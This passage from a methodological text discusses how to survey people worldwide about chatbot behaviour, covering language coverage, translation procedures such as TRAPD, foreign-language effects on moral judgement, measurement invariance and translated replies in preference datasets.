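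share giving the same answer twice = s + (1 − s) ÷ 2

So if 70% repeat their answer, only 40% have a stable view. Random answers also pull the result towards 50%. If 80% of the people with stable views prefer the cautious reply, the survey result will be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%, or 62%.

Giving people information first can make their answers more stable, but it can also steer those answers. Before the Global Assembly, 32% of members said climate change wasn't a global crisis, yet the evaluators heard no climate denial in the discussions. They also heard no deep criticism of capitalism, which Curato and colleagues think may be due to how the experts framed the evidence. An organiser who uses a developer's own materials to explain AI runs the same risk.

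### Should these answers count equally?

One argument for counting offline people's answers equally is that discounting them would give less say to people who already have little. Offline people are more often poor, rural and female than internet users, and many are offline because of the price of access. Elections also count votes equally, regardless of how much each voter knows. And many daily chatbot users have never considered how a chatbot should talk to someone about stopping a medicine, so their answers may be just as improvised as those of people who are offline.

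The objection is that the survey average would be hard to interpret. If half the answers depend on which description the interviewer read out, combining them with the views of experienced users mixes people's opinions with the effects of the organiser's wording. Users also deal with the system's faults every day, and non-users have no basis for judging whether its warnings are helpful or tiresome.

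How much this matters depends on the country. If 60% of online people and 45% of offline people prefer the cautious answer, as in the earlier example, the worldwide figure is 56% when everyone counts equally and 58% when offline people count half. In a typical low-income country, counting offline people half raises the figure from just under 50% to 52%, which changes the majority answer.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the organiser separates questions anyone can answer from those that require experience with the product. Someone who has never used a chatbot can judge whether a sick neighbour should get a warning or a free choice, and that judgement deserves the same weight as anyone else's. Questions about how the product works in daily use should go only to people who have used it. For the questions put to everyone, the organiser can publish the online and offline results side by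 side, with the share of each group that had no opinion, so that readers can apply a different weighting if they prefer.

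## Choosing which languages to offer

A survey offered only in English can't include a woman in rural Bihar who doesn't speak it, even if an interviewer reaches her by phone or at her door. Each added language costs money for translation, testing and interviewers, and the later ones reach fewer people than the first few.

### How many languages reach how many people

The reference catalogue Ethnologue lists 7,164 living languages. According to its *How many languages are there in the world?*, 23 of them account for more than half the world's population. The table adds up 2026 estimates of native speakers, starting with the largest language and counting the main varieties of Chinese and Arabic separately.

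| Languages offered | Share of people who have one of them as a first language |
|---|---|
| 1 (Mandarin) | 12% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 29 | 56% |

The 29th language, Bhojpuri, has 53 million native speakers. In a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the world, that would be about six people.

Coverage estimates are much higher when they include second-language speakers. *Babel* (2025), which presents a language model for 25 languages, puts their reach at more than 90% of the world's population. *MuBench* (2025), a test of models in 61 languages, gives figures of over 60% for native speakers alone and over 99% with second-language speakers included. But *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, cites an estimate that only 88% of people use one of the 200 most common languages as a first or second language. If that is right, 61 languages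 can't reach 99%. The higher figures probably come from adding up the speakers of each language, which counts a person who speaks both Hindi and English as two people.

An organiser needs to know how many people each language adds to those already covered. Suppose 600 people in a group of 1,000 can answer in language A. If 350 people speak language B and 300 of them also speak A, offering B adds only 50 people. If 150 people speak language C and 30 of them also speak A, offering C adds 120. The organiser should therefore translate into C first, although B has more than twice as many speakers.

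This calculation requires data on which languages each person speaks. In 2008 and 2009, Afrobarometer asked 27,713 people in 20 African countries which languages they spoke well.

### Why official languages are a poor guide

Nigeria's official language is English. Nigerian Pidgin has no official status and only about 5 million native speakers, but another 116 million people speak it as a second language. An organiser who looked only at official languages or the languages with the most native speakers would miss Pidgin.

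About 335 million people use Modern Standard Arabic, the official written form of Arabic, but nobody grows up speaking it. Children learn a local variety at home and the standard form at school, so a written questionnaire suits people who stayed in school. An interviewer in Cairo would do better to speak Egyptian Arabic.

People who understand each other's speech may not be able to read the same text. Hindi and Urdu speakers understand each other in everyday conversation but use different scripts, so one carefully worded recording might serve both, while a written survey needs two versions. Other people speak one language at home and have learned to read only in another. Organisers should ask people separately which language they prefer to hear and which they prefer to read.

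The number of speakers a language has can depend on where one language ends and another begins. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' grammar and translation, notes that Ethnologue gives only a range of 10,000 to 1 million speakers for Cusco-Collao Quechua. Peru's 2017 census counted 3.8 million native speakers of all Quechua varieties, which have about 7 million speakers in total. An organiser would have to test a single translation with speakers of several varieties before claiming to have reached 7 million people with it.

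### The 5% rule

Established surveys usually choose languages by setting a minimum share of speakers. The European Social Survey's *Translation* requires national teams to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 5% of the population speaks as a first language. Afrobarometer's *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2022) applies the same threshold to the expected sample, but recommends no more than six local-language versions per country because of cost and complexity.

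India shows how much the threshold matters. The table uses first languages from the 2011 census.

| Minimum share of speakers | Languages | Share of Indians covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 (Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil) | 71% |
| 3% | 9 (adds Gujarati, Urdu, Kannada, Odia) | 86% |
| 2% | 11 (adds Malayalam, Punjabi) | 92% |
| 1% | 13 (adds Assamese, Maithili) | 94% |

The 5% rule leaves out the first languages of 29% of Indians, or about 420 million people today. Gujarati misses the threshold with 55 million speakers, while a language in Iceland would need fewer than 20,000 to meet it. Many of these Indians can answer in Hindi or another language on the list, but they may find that harder than using their first language.

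The 71% is also a high estimate, because the census grouped dozens of languages under Hindi. Of the 528 million people in that group, only 322 million named Hindi itself as their mother tongue, and 51 million named Bhojpuri. If standard Hindi worked only for those who named Hindi, the five languages would cover 54% of Indians.

A percentage threshold also doesn't account for sample size. Suppose each extra version costs $3,000 to translate and test. Going from five languages to eleven would cost $18,000 and let another 21% of Indians answer in their first language. That is about 38 people in a worldwide survey with 178 interviews in India, or roughly $480 per person, compared with about 420 people in a survey of 2,000 Indians, or $43 per person.

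The organiser can compare that cost with the error from leaving people out. If the missing 29% differ from other Indians by 15 percentage points and none of them take part, India's result is off by 4.4 points and the worldwide result by about 0.8. The six extra languages are therefore easier to justify for a survey that reports on India than for one that reports only a worldwide average.

### What an English requirement changes

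About 1.5 billion people, or 18% of the world's population, speak English, and fewer read it well enough to compare long chatbot replies. If the other 82% differ from English speakers by an average of 15 points, even a perfect sample of English speakers will differ from the worldwide average by about 12 points.

Those who do take part may also answer differently in English. Pérez, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered*, tested this with 1,645 Latino adults in the United States who said they read both English and Spanish very well. They randomly assigned each person to English or Spanish. Participants read a message about Covid-19 that stressed either individuals or communities, and rated four proposed measures, including a mask mandate and proof of vaccination.

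Whichever message they read, people who answered in Spanish were 5 to 6 points less supportive on a 100-point scale than people who read the message about individuals and answered in English. The researchers had predicted that Spanish would increase support by bringing communal values to mind.

One possible explanation is that people more easily recall what they learned in the language of the interview. What they learn may also differ by language. Between January 2020 and June 2022, three English-language television networks broadcast an average of 754 stories about Covid-19, compared with 475 on two Spanish-language networks. If recall depends on language in this way, a Nigerian who learned about AI in English and about family duties in Hausa might judge the same chatbot reply differently in each language. Neither answer is more genuine, but when the questions are about rules for a chatbot,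 the best language is probably the one in which the person would use the chatbot.

Random assignment matters in such experiments because people who choose different languages often differ in other ways. In *The Development and Validation of the Indian Family Violence and Control Scale*, average scores for controlling behaviour were 5.97 in Hindi interviews, 4.85 in Marathi and 0.80 in English, though only five of the 630 interviews were in English. Family income explained the association between language and score. If people choose their own language, an organiser can't treat the gap between the English and Hindi answers as an effect of language.

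### Moral judgement in a foreign language

Psychologists have studied the effect of a foreign language on moral judgment most closely with the footbridge dilemma, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a stranger in front of it. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people were more willing to push the stranger when they considered the dilemma in a foreign language. They suggested that using a foreign language weakens emotional reactions.

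Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same effect in the footbridge dilemma but not in the trolley dilemma, which involves no push. Emotions were weaker in both dilemmas, so they could not explain why the effect appeared in only one. Geipel and colleagues proposed that using a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to recall.

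Later work suggests that the effect is small and depends on the question. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 9,672 people. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. It was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, but 0.11 for impersonal ones and 0.12 for everyday moral judgements, neither of which was clearly different from zero. If a question splits people evenly in their own language, an effect of 0.32 would move the split to about 63–37, and one of 0.12 to about 55–45.

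A pooled analysis of 91 experiments on moral dilemmas and risky choices, with 13,886 participants, gave a similar result. The odds of making the more utilitarian or less biased choice were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language as in people's own. If 30% make that choice in their own language, about 36% would do so in a foreign one. But the experiments varied so much that the foreign-language figure in a new experiment would likely fall anywhere from 11% to 72%.

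Researchers disagree about whether fluency removes the foreign language effect. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found that more proficient speakers were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found no influence of proficiency, but found that the similarity between the two languages mattered. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, concludes that proficiency affects answers to personal dilemmas but rarely to impersonal ones. Most studies asked people to rate their own skill, and the scales differed, which may explain some of the disagreement.

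Some studies find no effect. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, gave 52 students 16 dilemmas, half in Catalan and half in Spanish, and found no difference between the languages in their choices, speed or emotional ratings. The students had been fluent in both languages since childhood, so this was a weak test of what happens in a language learned later. The format may also matter, since Susanne Brouwer found an effect among Dutch people who listened to dilemmas in English but not among others who read them.

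The evidence suggests that using a foreign language shifts answers to everyday questions about chatbots by perhaps 5 percentage points or less. Excluding everyone who doesn't know English could easily distort the results more. Language may have a larger effect on questions about breaking a norm, such as lying to a relative. An organiser can test for this by randomly assigning bilingual participants to English or their own language, but with 500 people in each group, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

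### Four ways to add a language

Professional translation gives everyone the same tested wording, but not every translator suits a survey. Afrobarometer warns that some professionals write formal or academic versions of a language, and suggests journalists from local radio stations, who know how people talk. It also wants translations finished at least a month before interviewers' training. (The next section covers how to check that translated questions mean the same thing.)

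Preference datasets are much more expensive to translate than questionnaires. OpenAI's CoVal covers 986 prompts with four replies each. If the average reply has 200 words and translation costs 10 cents a word, translating the replies into one more language costs about $79,000, before anyone checks the translation. A 1,000-word questionnaire would cost $100 at the same rate.

Interviewers who speak a respondent's language can survey people who can't read. But Afrobarometer has found that good translations often go unused, in some cases because the interviewers sent to a region don't speak its languages. It now asks national teams to plan routes around the languages interviewers speak and to hire people who speak several. Each tablet holds every language version of the questionnaire, so an interviewer can switch during an interview. When interviewers speak a language but can't read its script,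 they work with the translator to write out the questions phonetically.

With voice recordings, respondents also don't have to read, and they all hear the same wording without an interviewer who speaks their language having to be on every call. Recordings suit languages that people rarely write. But as in phone interviews, listeners can compare two short replies but not four long ones. Someone also has to transcribe or translate spoken answers to open questions.

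Live machine translation lets people who speak different languages respond to one another. Banks reports that the organisers of the Global Dialogues translate the questions into seven languages by machine, and people then adapt them to local cultures. During the 30-minute sessions, the platform automatically translates each participant's comments for the other language groups. The process takes one to two weeks from question design to first results, which is faster than any team of human translators could manage with 1,000 people.

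But a participant in Brazil who votes on a comment from Indonesia is voting on a machine translation. If it turns "the AI should advise" into "the AI should decide", the participant is voting on a claim the commenter didn't make. Banks's account, published by the company that supplies the participants, gives no error rate for the translations. Offering seven languages also leaves many people out, since even the seven largest are the first languages of only about 34% of the world's population.

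Machine translation now covers far more languages than that, but the translations may be poor. *Omnilingual MT* covers 1,600 languages, less than a quarter of those in use, and models have very little text to learn from in many of them. In *MuBench*'s samples of web text from 2022 to 2024, English made up 42.6% and Tamil 0.09%. English had more than 470 times as much text as Tamil, but only about five times as many native speakers. *M-GATE* places Tagalog in a lower tier partly because so much of the Philippine web is in English.

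An organiser should therefore test the translation system on replies from its own project. Two fluent speakers can compare a random sample of translated replies with the originals and mark any change in meaning. If they find no serious errors in 50 replies, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%; if they find none in 150, it could be as high as about 2%. Where the error rate is too high, human translators can correct the replies before anyone votes, but the discussion is then no longer live.

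### Languages lost after collection

Researchers may remove languages from a dataset even after an organiser has paid to include several. Multilingual data are already rare. Apart from their own Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues knew of only one open multilingual dataset of human preferences, OpenAssistant, which is mostly in English and Spanish.

*PALMs*, which trained one model per country, first used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to translate Community Alignment's Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian data into English. This made sense because if one model learned from Hindi and another from Italian, differences between them might come from the languages rather than from people's preferences. The study left multilingual models for later work.

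The translation can also remove the reason for a preference. Hindi has several words for "you" that express different degrees of respect. An older person might reject a reply that uses the familiar *tum* and choose one that uses the respectful *aap*. In English both become "you", and the model may instead learn from some accidental difference between the replies. Translation errors add more noise and affect the American data least, because most of it needs no translation.

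*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examined whether people prefer chatbot replies that agree with them, instead kept Community Alignment's non-English languages in the main analysis. The researchers then repeated the analysis on the English comparisons alone, which made up 28.7% of those they had graded, and reached the same conclusion. In those comparisons, people's favourite was the single most agreeable of the four replies only 4.8% of the time.

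Researchers who need to translate could do something similar by training one model on the original text and another on the translation, then comparing them on the same questions. This requires the organiser to release the original words alongside any translation and to record the language each person used, as Afrobarometer does for every interview.

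## Making questions mean the same thing in every language

A grammatically correct translation can still change the meaning of a question. In an English survey, "Does AI keep you up at night?" means "Does AI worry you?", but a word-for-word Spanish translation means "Does AI stop you from sleeping?" Someone who happily chats with a bot until 2 a.m. would say yes, and the organiser would wrongly count them as worried about AI.

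Real surveys have had similar trouble. The University of Michigan's translation guidelines cite five surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States that asked people to rate their own health. Translators had worded the answer option "fair" inconsistently, which changed the distribution of answers. In the World Values Survey, some countries changed their translations between rounds, so researchers can't tell whether values there changed or only the wording did.

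### Five steps to a translation

The recommended procedure for translating a survey is TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Before it starts, the organiser needs an English text that is easy to translate. The organiser can help by replacing idioms with plain statements, having someone translate a draft while the original can still change, and attaching notes on difficult words. For example, a translator could need a note on whether "worried" means mild unease or fear.

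1. Translation: two people translate the questionnaire independently and write down their doubts. Both work from the original, because a Catalan version made from the Spanish one would repeat its errors.
2. Review: a reviewer goes through both versions with the translators, and they settle on one text. Talking the questions through exposes bookish phrases that people would write but never say.
3. Adjudication: one person makes the final decisions and approves the text for testing.
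4. Pretesting: the team tries the questions on people from the target population. *Documenting Survey Translation* (2020) allows for interviews, a small trial survey, or both.
5. Documentation: the team records its choices and the reasons for them, so that nobody changes the meaning by accident when repeating the survey.

Suppose two translators are given the question "Should a chatbot warn people before it gives medical advice?" One might translate "warn" into Spanish as *advertir*, which suggests danger, and the other as *avisar*, which is closer to letting someone know. The reviewer sees the difference and asks the question's author how serious a warning is meant, which nobody would have thought to ask with only one translator.

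A second translation costs more, but the Michigan guidelines argue that the translators' knowledge of the text improves the review enough to justify the cost. An organiser who can't afford two full translations can divide the questionnaire between two people, with some overlap.

### Why back-translation misses errors

Many researchers rely on back-translation instead. Behr and Hanke (2019) list its basic steps: translate the questionnaire, translate the result back into the original language, compare the two versions in that language, and correct the translation. The method appeals to researchers because it lets them check a translation into a language they don't read.

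Back-translation can miss translation problems. The literal Spanish version of "Does AI keep you up at night?" translates back into perfect English. A skilled back-translator may also guess what the author meant and turn *avisar* into "warn", which hides the problem. A stiff, formal translation can also come back as ordinary English.

In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people compared the same originals and back-translations, they didn't consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers then checked the translations themselves. Their checks showed that back-translation had uncovered some real problems, but had also raised a number of false alarms and missed many other problems.

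The Michigan guidelines no longer recommend the method. It still has some use as an extra check because it can reveal a missing question or a reversed answer scale. Behr and Hanke object most to using it as the only check.

### How Gallup wrote its AI questions

Gallup changed its questions for the 2026 World Poll a good deal during pretesting. Lau and Nugroho describe how interviewers began by asking people what AI meant to them. Most talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans called any AI tool "ChatGPT".

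Gallup first tried defining AI abstractly, as something that lets devices do things that usually require human thinking. This confused people more than it helped them. The final definition lists common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names tools that vary by country.

Gallup varied the wording here to keep the meaning as similar as possible across countries, but the variation could itself skew the results. If interviewers name a famous app in one country and an obscure one in another, more people in the first may say they have heard of AI, even if awareness is equal. Gallup plans to check whether its definition produces comparable answers.

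Another draft question asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants had a lot to say, but many would not choose between the two. An Indian woman described herself as 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A British participant was worried about jobs for young people but not about their own job. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. Pew's question avoided part of this problem by offering "equally excited and concerned" as an answer.

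Gallup also found that "daily" use grouped people who open a chatbot once a day with people who use one all day. The two groups felt very differently about AI, so the final scale separates them.

Gallup's 48 pretest interviews in four countries come to 12 per country, which is usually enough to catch common problems but often too few to catch rarer ones. If a question confuses 20% of people in one of those countries, there is about a 7% chance (0.8^12) that none of the 12 interviewees will be confused. If it confuses 5%, the chance is 54%. Interviews in India also can't reveal a problem that exists only in Indonesia.

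### AI surveys that nobody tested

Many academic surveys about AI don't report testing their materials before collecting data. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that asked the public about AI, most of them published between 2022 and early 2024, and found that 38 reported no such test. Eleven of the 44 had no author affiliated with the countries they studied, and only six had an author from the Global South.

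Tahaei and colleagues also criticise their own pilot survey, which asked 282 people in Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the UK and the United States about AI's benefits and risks. They had followed the standard advice, with five expert reviewers and two small trials. People with experience of other countries still raised points the team had missed when they went through the draft. One was that in Japan the word for "story" could suggest either facts or gossip, which mattered because two questions asked for stories about AI. The survey was only in English, but some participants answered in other languages.

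From this evidence, Tahaei and colleagues conclude that AI surveys are prone to Western assumptions. Their review supports this only indirectly, because it recorded who wrote the surveys and whether they reported any testing, not how people understood the questions. An untested question may work well, and some teams may have tested questions without saying so. The review also left out pollsters such as Gallup and Pew. Still, most of the reviewed papers give no evidence that participants understood the questions as intended.

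Tahaei and colleagues also argue that even a good translation can miss what matters locally. A questionnaire might ask in flawless Hausa whether a chatbot should respect a patient's choice, when many Hausa speakers would first want to know whether it should involve the family. An organiser can ask the same core questions everywhere, to compare answers across countries, and let people in each country add a few of their own.

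### When equal scores hide different attitudes

Pretests show how individuals understand a question. To find out whether countries' scores are comparable, researchers use a statistical model of how an attitude turns into an answer:

answer = τ + λ × attitude + error

Researchers can't directly observe the attitude, such as how cautious a person wants AI to be. λ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, and τ is the average answer of people whose attitude is at zero, a reference point that researchers set. Measurement invariance means that a question relates to the attitude in the same way in every group, so in this model λ and τ are the same for all groups.

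Suppose λ is 0.8 in two countries, and people rate a statement about caution from 1 to 5. In country A, τ is 3.4 and the average attitude is 0, so the average answer is 3.4. People in country B want more caution, with an average attitude of 0.5. But their translation is worded more strongly and is harder to agree with, so τ is only 3.0. Their average answer is 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 3.4. The organiser would report that the countries agree. If attitudes in the two countries had been equal, the same translation would have produced a false gap of 0.4 points.

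A difference in λ between countries distorts comparisons of the gaps between groups within them. If young and old people differ by one unit of attitude in both countries, their answers differ by 0.8 points where λ is 0.8 and by 0.4 where it is 0.4, so the generation gap would look twice as wide in the first country.

Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
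|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which attitude | The basic structure of the attitude |
| Metric | The above, and λ | How the attitude relates to age, income and so on |
| Scalar | The above, and τ | Countries' average attitudes |

To test for them, researchers fit the model to all countries at once, first letting λ and τ vary, then forcing λ to be equal across countries, then τ as well. If the fit gets much worse at some step, the values made equal at that step probably differ. Researchers often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is the best score. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, cites a common rule that the CFI should fall by no more than 0.01 at each step. This rule is a convention, and *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) uses a different one, allowing a fall of up to 0.02 for λ but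 only 0.01 for τ.

The test needs several questions about the same attitude. In the example above, country B's stronger attitude should raise its average by 0.4 on every question. If B's τ is 0.4 lower on one of three questions, that question stands out because the two countries' averages are equal on it, while B's is higher on the other two. If B's τ is 0.4 lower on all three, the averages are equal on every question, so the model fits perfectly and the researcher wrongly concludes that the countries' attitudes are equal.

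Bratt found a case of this in the European Social Survey's questions about trust. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered in the next round, while there was no such drop in countries that kept interviewers. The change of method evidently lowered the trust people reported.

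Bratt then applied alignment, a version of the test that tolerates small differences and counts how many λ and τ values differ noticeably between countries. For political trust, 18% differed in the pandemic round, compared with 27% in the round before and 23% in the round after. The answers therefore looked more comparable in the pandemic round, although they were actually less comparable. The same can happen when an organiser surveys some countries by phone and others online, and passing an invariance test doesn't rule it out.

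### Habits in using the answer scale

People's answering habits can also shift all their answers at once. Some people, for example, tend to agree with any statement. Suppose 70% of people in a country agree that a chatbot should add warnings to medical advice, and 55% agree that it should leave them out. These figures add up to 125%, so at least 25% agreed with both. An organiser who asked only the first question would have overestimated support for warnings. Asking both questions reveals the habit. Gallup's yes-or-no questions about feelings may have the same problem, since people who tend to say yes can report every feeling on the list.

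Some people tend to choose the ends of a rating scale, and others stay closer to the middle. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries favour a rule and 40% oppose it, and they answer on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly favour). If everyone in the first country answers 5 or 1, the average is 3.4. If everyone in the second answers 4 or 2, the average is 3.2. Reporting the share in favour instead of the average removes this difference.

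Anchoring vignettes offer another correction. Respondents rate themselves and then rate short descriptions of other people or things on the same scale. For example, two people say they want a chatbot whose caution is 4 out of 5. They then rate a chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines and sends everyone to a doctor. The first rates its caution at 5 and the second at 3. So the first wants a chatbot less cautious than this one, and the second wants one that is more cautious.

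The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used the method in 2004 to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents in their raw answers, but they had less when their answers were measured against the vignettes.

Vignettes take interview time, and they assume that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the descriptions, and that everyone understands each description the same way. The second assumption again depends on translation, although a description of a chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines is probably easier to translate than a word such as "cautious".

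### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. The main dispute is over emancipative values, political scientist Christian Welzel's index of support for personal freedom and equal opportunity. The index combines World Values Survey answers on subjects such as divorce, gender equality and people's say in decisions.

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested this index, Welzel's companion index of secular values, and the two older scales by Inglehart and Welzel. They found little evidence that the older scales correspond to real underlying attitudes. Welzel's indices did somewhat better, but the values seemed comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. This matters for AI research because Meta used the two older scales to design and score the chatbot replies in its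 five-country survey.

*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) also found that the index as a whole isn't comparable across countries and that it mixes different values, but the part about personal choices, such as divorce and abortion, seemed comparable.

*Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2015) argues that researchers should judge an index by how well it relates to other things, such as democracy, and not by whether its questions are consistent with one another. In a response that Rudnev published on his website (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016), Welzel complained that scholars throw out useful measures because they put this consistency first.

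An index can be useful even if its parts are unrelated. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, where it makes sense to add up beer, wine and spirits whether or not people who drink one also drink the others.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue mathematically in *Non-invariance?* that tests often fail because answer scales have end points and countries' averages differ, not because people understand the questions differently. If 2% of people in one country accept abortion and 20% accept divorce, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers can't exceed 0.29, even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. In a country where the shares are 50% and 60%, it can reach 0.82. A standard test could fail because of that difference, even if the questions mean the same thing in both countries.

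Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that other versions of the test avoid this problem because they treat answers as ordered categories instead of ordinary numbers. They also said that Welzel and colleagues hadn't justified treating values like a total of drinks. Finally, they objected that relating an index to democracy can't show that its scores are comparable across countries, because the relationship is only meaningful if they already are. For example, if people in democracies feel freer to admit liberal views, the index will rise with democracy even if private values are the same everywhere.

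Ronald Fischer and colleagues made a similar point in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, using simulations and the World Values Survey's questions on personal choice. They agreed that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but showed that an index can relate to other variables as theory predicts and still be biased. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) replied in *Against the Mainstream*, offering a mathematical proof that differences in averages cause the tests to fail when scales have end points.

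Welzel and colleagues argue persuasively that a failed standard test doesn't prove that people misunderstood the questions. But their alternative, checking scores against outside data, is of little help to AI developers. Political scientists can compare an index of values with decades of data on democracy, but developers have no comparable record for checking how cautious people want a chatbot to be.

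In Bratt's study of more than 540,000 people in 39 European countries, simple national averages of trust correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores that corrected for differences in λ and τ. Either score would have ranked the countries in almost the same order. The two agreed less closely on trends within a country; for political trust in Belgium, the correlation over time was only 0.79. The simple averages also made the results look more precise than they were. The two kinds of score agreed just as closely in the pandemic round, when the change of method had distorted the answers, so their agreement can't rule out a shared bias.

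### Tests of AI-attitude scales

Most scales for measuring attitudes to AI have never been tested across countries. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026) reviewed 51 studies that developed or adapted such scales between 2022 and mid-2026. Only four collected data in more than one country, while 16 used samples from Turkey alone. The scales divide attitudes to AI into between one and six parts, and even scales with the same number of parts can measure different things. One two-part scale separates positive from negative attitudes, while another separates effects on the workforce from benefits for patients. Sharing the label "AI attitude" therefore isn't enough to make scores from different scales comparable.

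Researchers often translate a scale and test it in one new country. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, surveyed 3,689 people with a Japanese version of a widely used scale. Despite back-translation and expert review, they had to remove one question because it was too weakly related to the attitude it was meant to measure. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, gave a Chinese version of another scale to 920 students and tested whether it measured attitudes the same way across genders and academic disciplines. Studies like these show whether a scale works within a country, but they don't test whether a score of 3.5 means the same thing in Japan or China as it does elsewhere.

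Some researchers compare countries without testing for invariance. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that participants in Germany scored 0.56 points higher than those in Serbia on positive attitudes to AI, a large gap, but warns that nobody had tested the scale's invariance between the two countries. A difference of 0.56 in the item intercepts (τ) would produce the same result even if attitudes in the two countries were the same.

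*Beyond Killer Robots*, the survey on military AI in nine countries, did test whether its questions meant the same thing in each country. λ was similar across countries, so researchers can compare how support relates to other characteristics. The result for τ depended on the model. In the model that treated support for military AI as a single attitude, the fit index fell by 0.015, more than the usual limit. In the model that separated lethal from non-lethal uses, it fell by 0.009, just within the limit. Comparisons of average support are therefore safer if they keep the two kinds of use separate, but even then a small gap between countries could come from the questions rather than a real difference in support.

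Researchers can also use a failed test to find the question at fault. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety* compared domestic and international students at a Chinese university. The fit index fell by 0.011 when the researchers forced τ to be equal for every question, but by only 0.001 when they let it differ for one. That question asked whether students worried about finding a satisfactory job after graduation, without mentioning AI.

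Survey scales can produce comparable scores in very different countries. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales* tested questions about water problems on 4,928 people in Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Uganda and the United States, through the Gallup World Poll. The results met or came close to the usual standards for scalar invariance. One likely reason is that running out of water is a concrete experience. An AI survey may also get more comparable answers by asking what people have done or seen, such as whether a chatbot ever gave them wrong advice, than by asking whether AI is good for society.

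### Translated chatbot replies

Preference datasets have a further problem, because people judge the translated text itself. Someone who rejects a cautious reply may dislike caution, or may dislike a clumsy sentence. A simple model of choice separates the two:

share choosing the cautious reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(v + f))

Here v is how much people prefer the content of the cautious reply, and f is how much more naturally it reads than the alternative. If people in two countries are evenly split on the content, v is 0. In the country that reads the original, f is also 0, and 50% choose the cautious reply. If the translation for the other country makes that reply stiffer than the alternative, so that f is −0.6, only 35% choose it. The developer sees a gap of 15 points and may conclude that the countries have different values. In the earlier model, f has the same effect as a difference in τ, and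 more interviews won't remove that effect.

Zhang and colleagues used professional translators for the replies in Meta's five-country survey, which should have limited such effects. But the ordinary Llama reply was most popular in the United States, where people read the original English, and least popular in India, where they answered in Hindi or English. The difference may reflect people's values, or the Llama reply may have lost more fluency in translation than the three prepared replies did.

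A developer can measure the effect of polish by preparing two versions of each reply in the same language, a plain translation and one polished by a native writer. Half the participants, chosen at random, compare the polished cautious reply with the plain direct one, and the other half compare the plain cautious reply with the polished direct one. Suppose 73% choose the cautious reply in the first group and 45% in the second. In the model, these shares give v + f = 1.0 and v − f = −0.2, so the preference for caution, v, is 0.4 and the effect of polish, f, is 0.6. If both replies were equally polished, about 60% would choose the cautious one. This estimate assumes that polish helps both replies equally, which the developer can check by also showing some people both replies in polished form.

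Another option is to have the chatbot write its replies directly in each language. These replies will usually sound more natural, and they are what local users would see. But their content may also change. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, some models' Hindi answers leaned more towards traditional and survival values than their English ones. Part of that shift could be error by the model that judged the replies, which was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the scale. If the shift is real, people in India and the United States who answer the same question are choosing between replies that express different values.

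A developer who wants to compare countries needs replies with the same content in every language, which requires careful translation. If the goal is to improve a chatbot in Hindi, the developer should ask people about replies written in Hindi rather than translated into it.

### Language models as translators

Language models can do part of this work. In a 2024 experiment, Erica Metheney and Lauren Yehle used ChatGPT to find features of survey questions that might cause trouble in translation. It produced useful warnings about problems such as formality, sensitive subjects and concepts that don't exist in the other language. An organiser can use a model this way before hiring translators.

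A model can write one of the two first drafts in TRAPD. It shouldn't write both, because the procedure relies on the translators making different mistakes. If each translator misses a given problem 20% of the time, independently of the other, both will miss it only 4% of the time. Two drafts from the same model may well share the same misreading, which would keep the figure close to 20%. The reviewer shouldn't know which draft came from the model, so that both are judged by the same standard.

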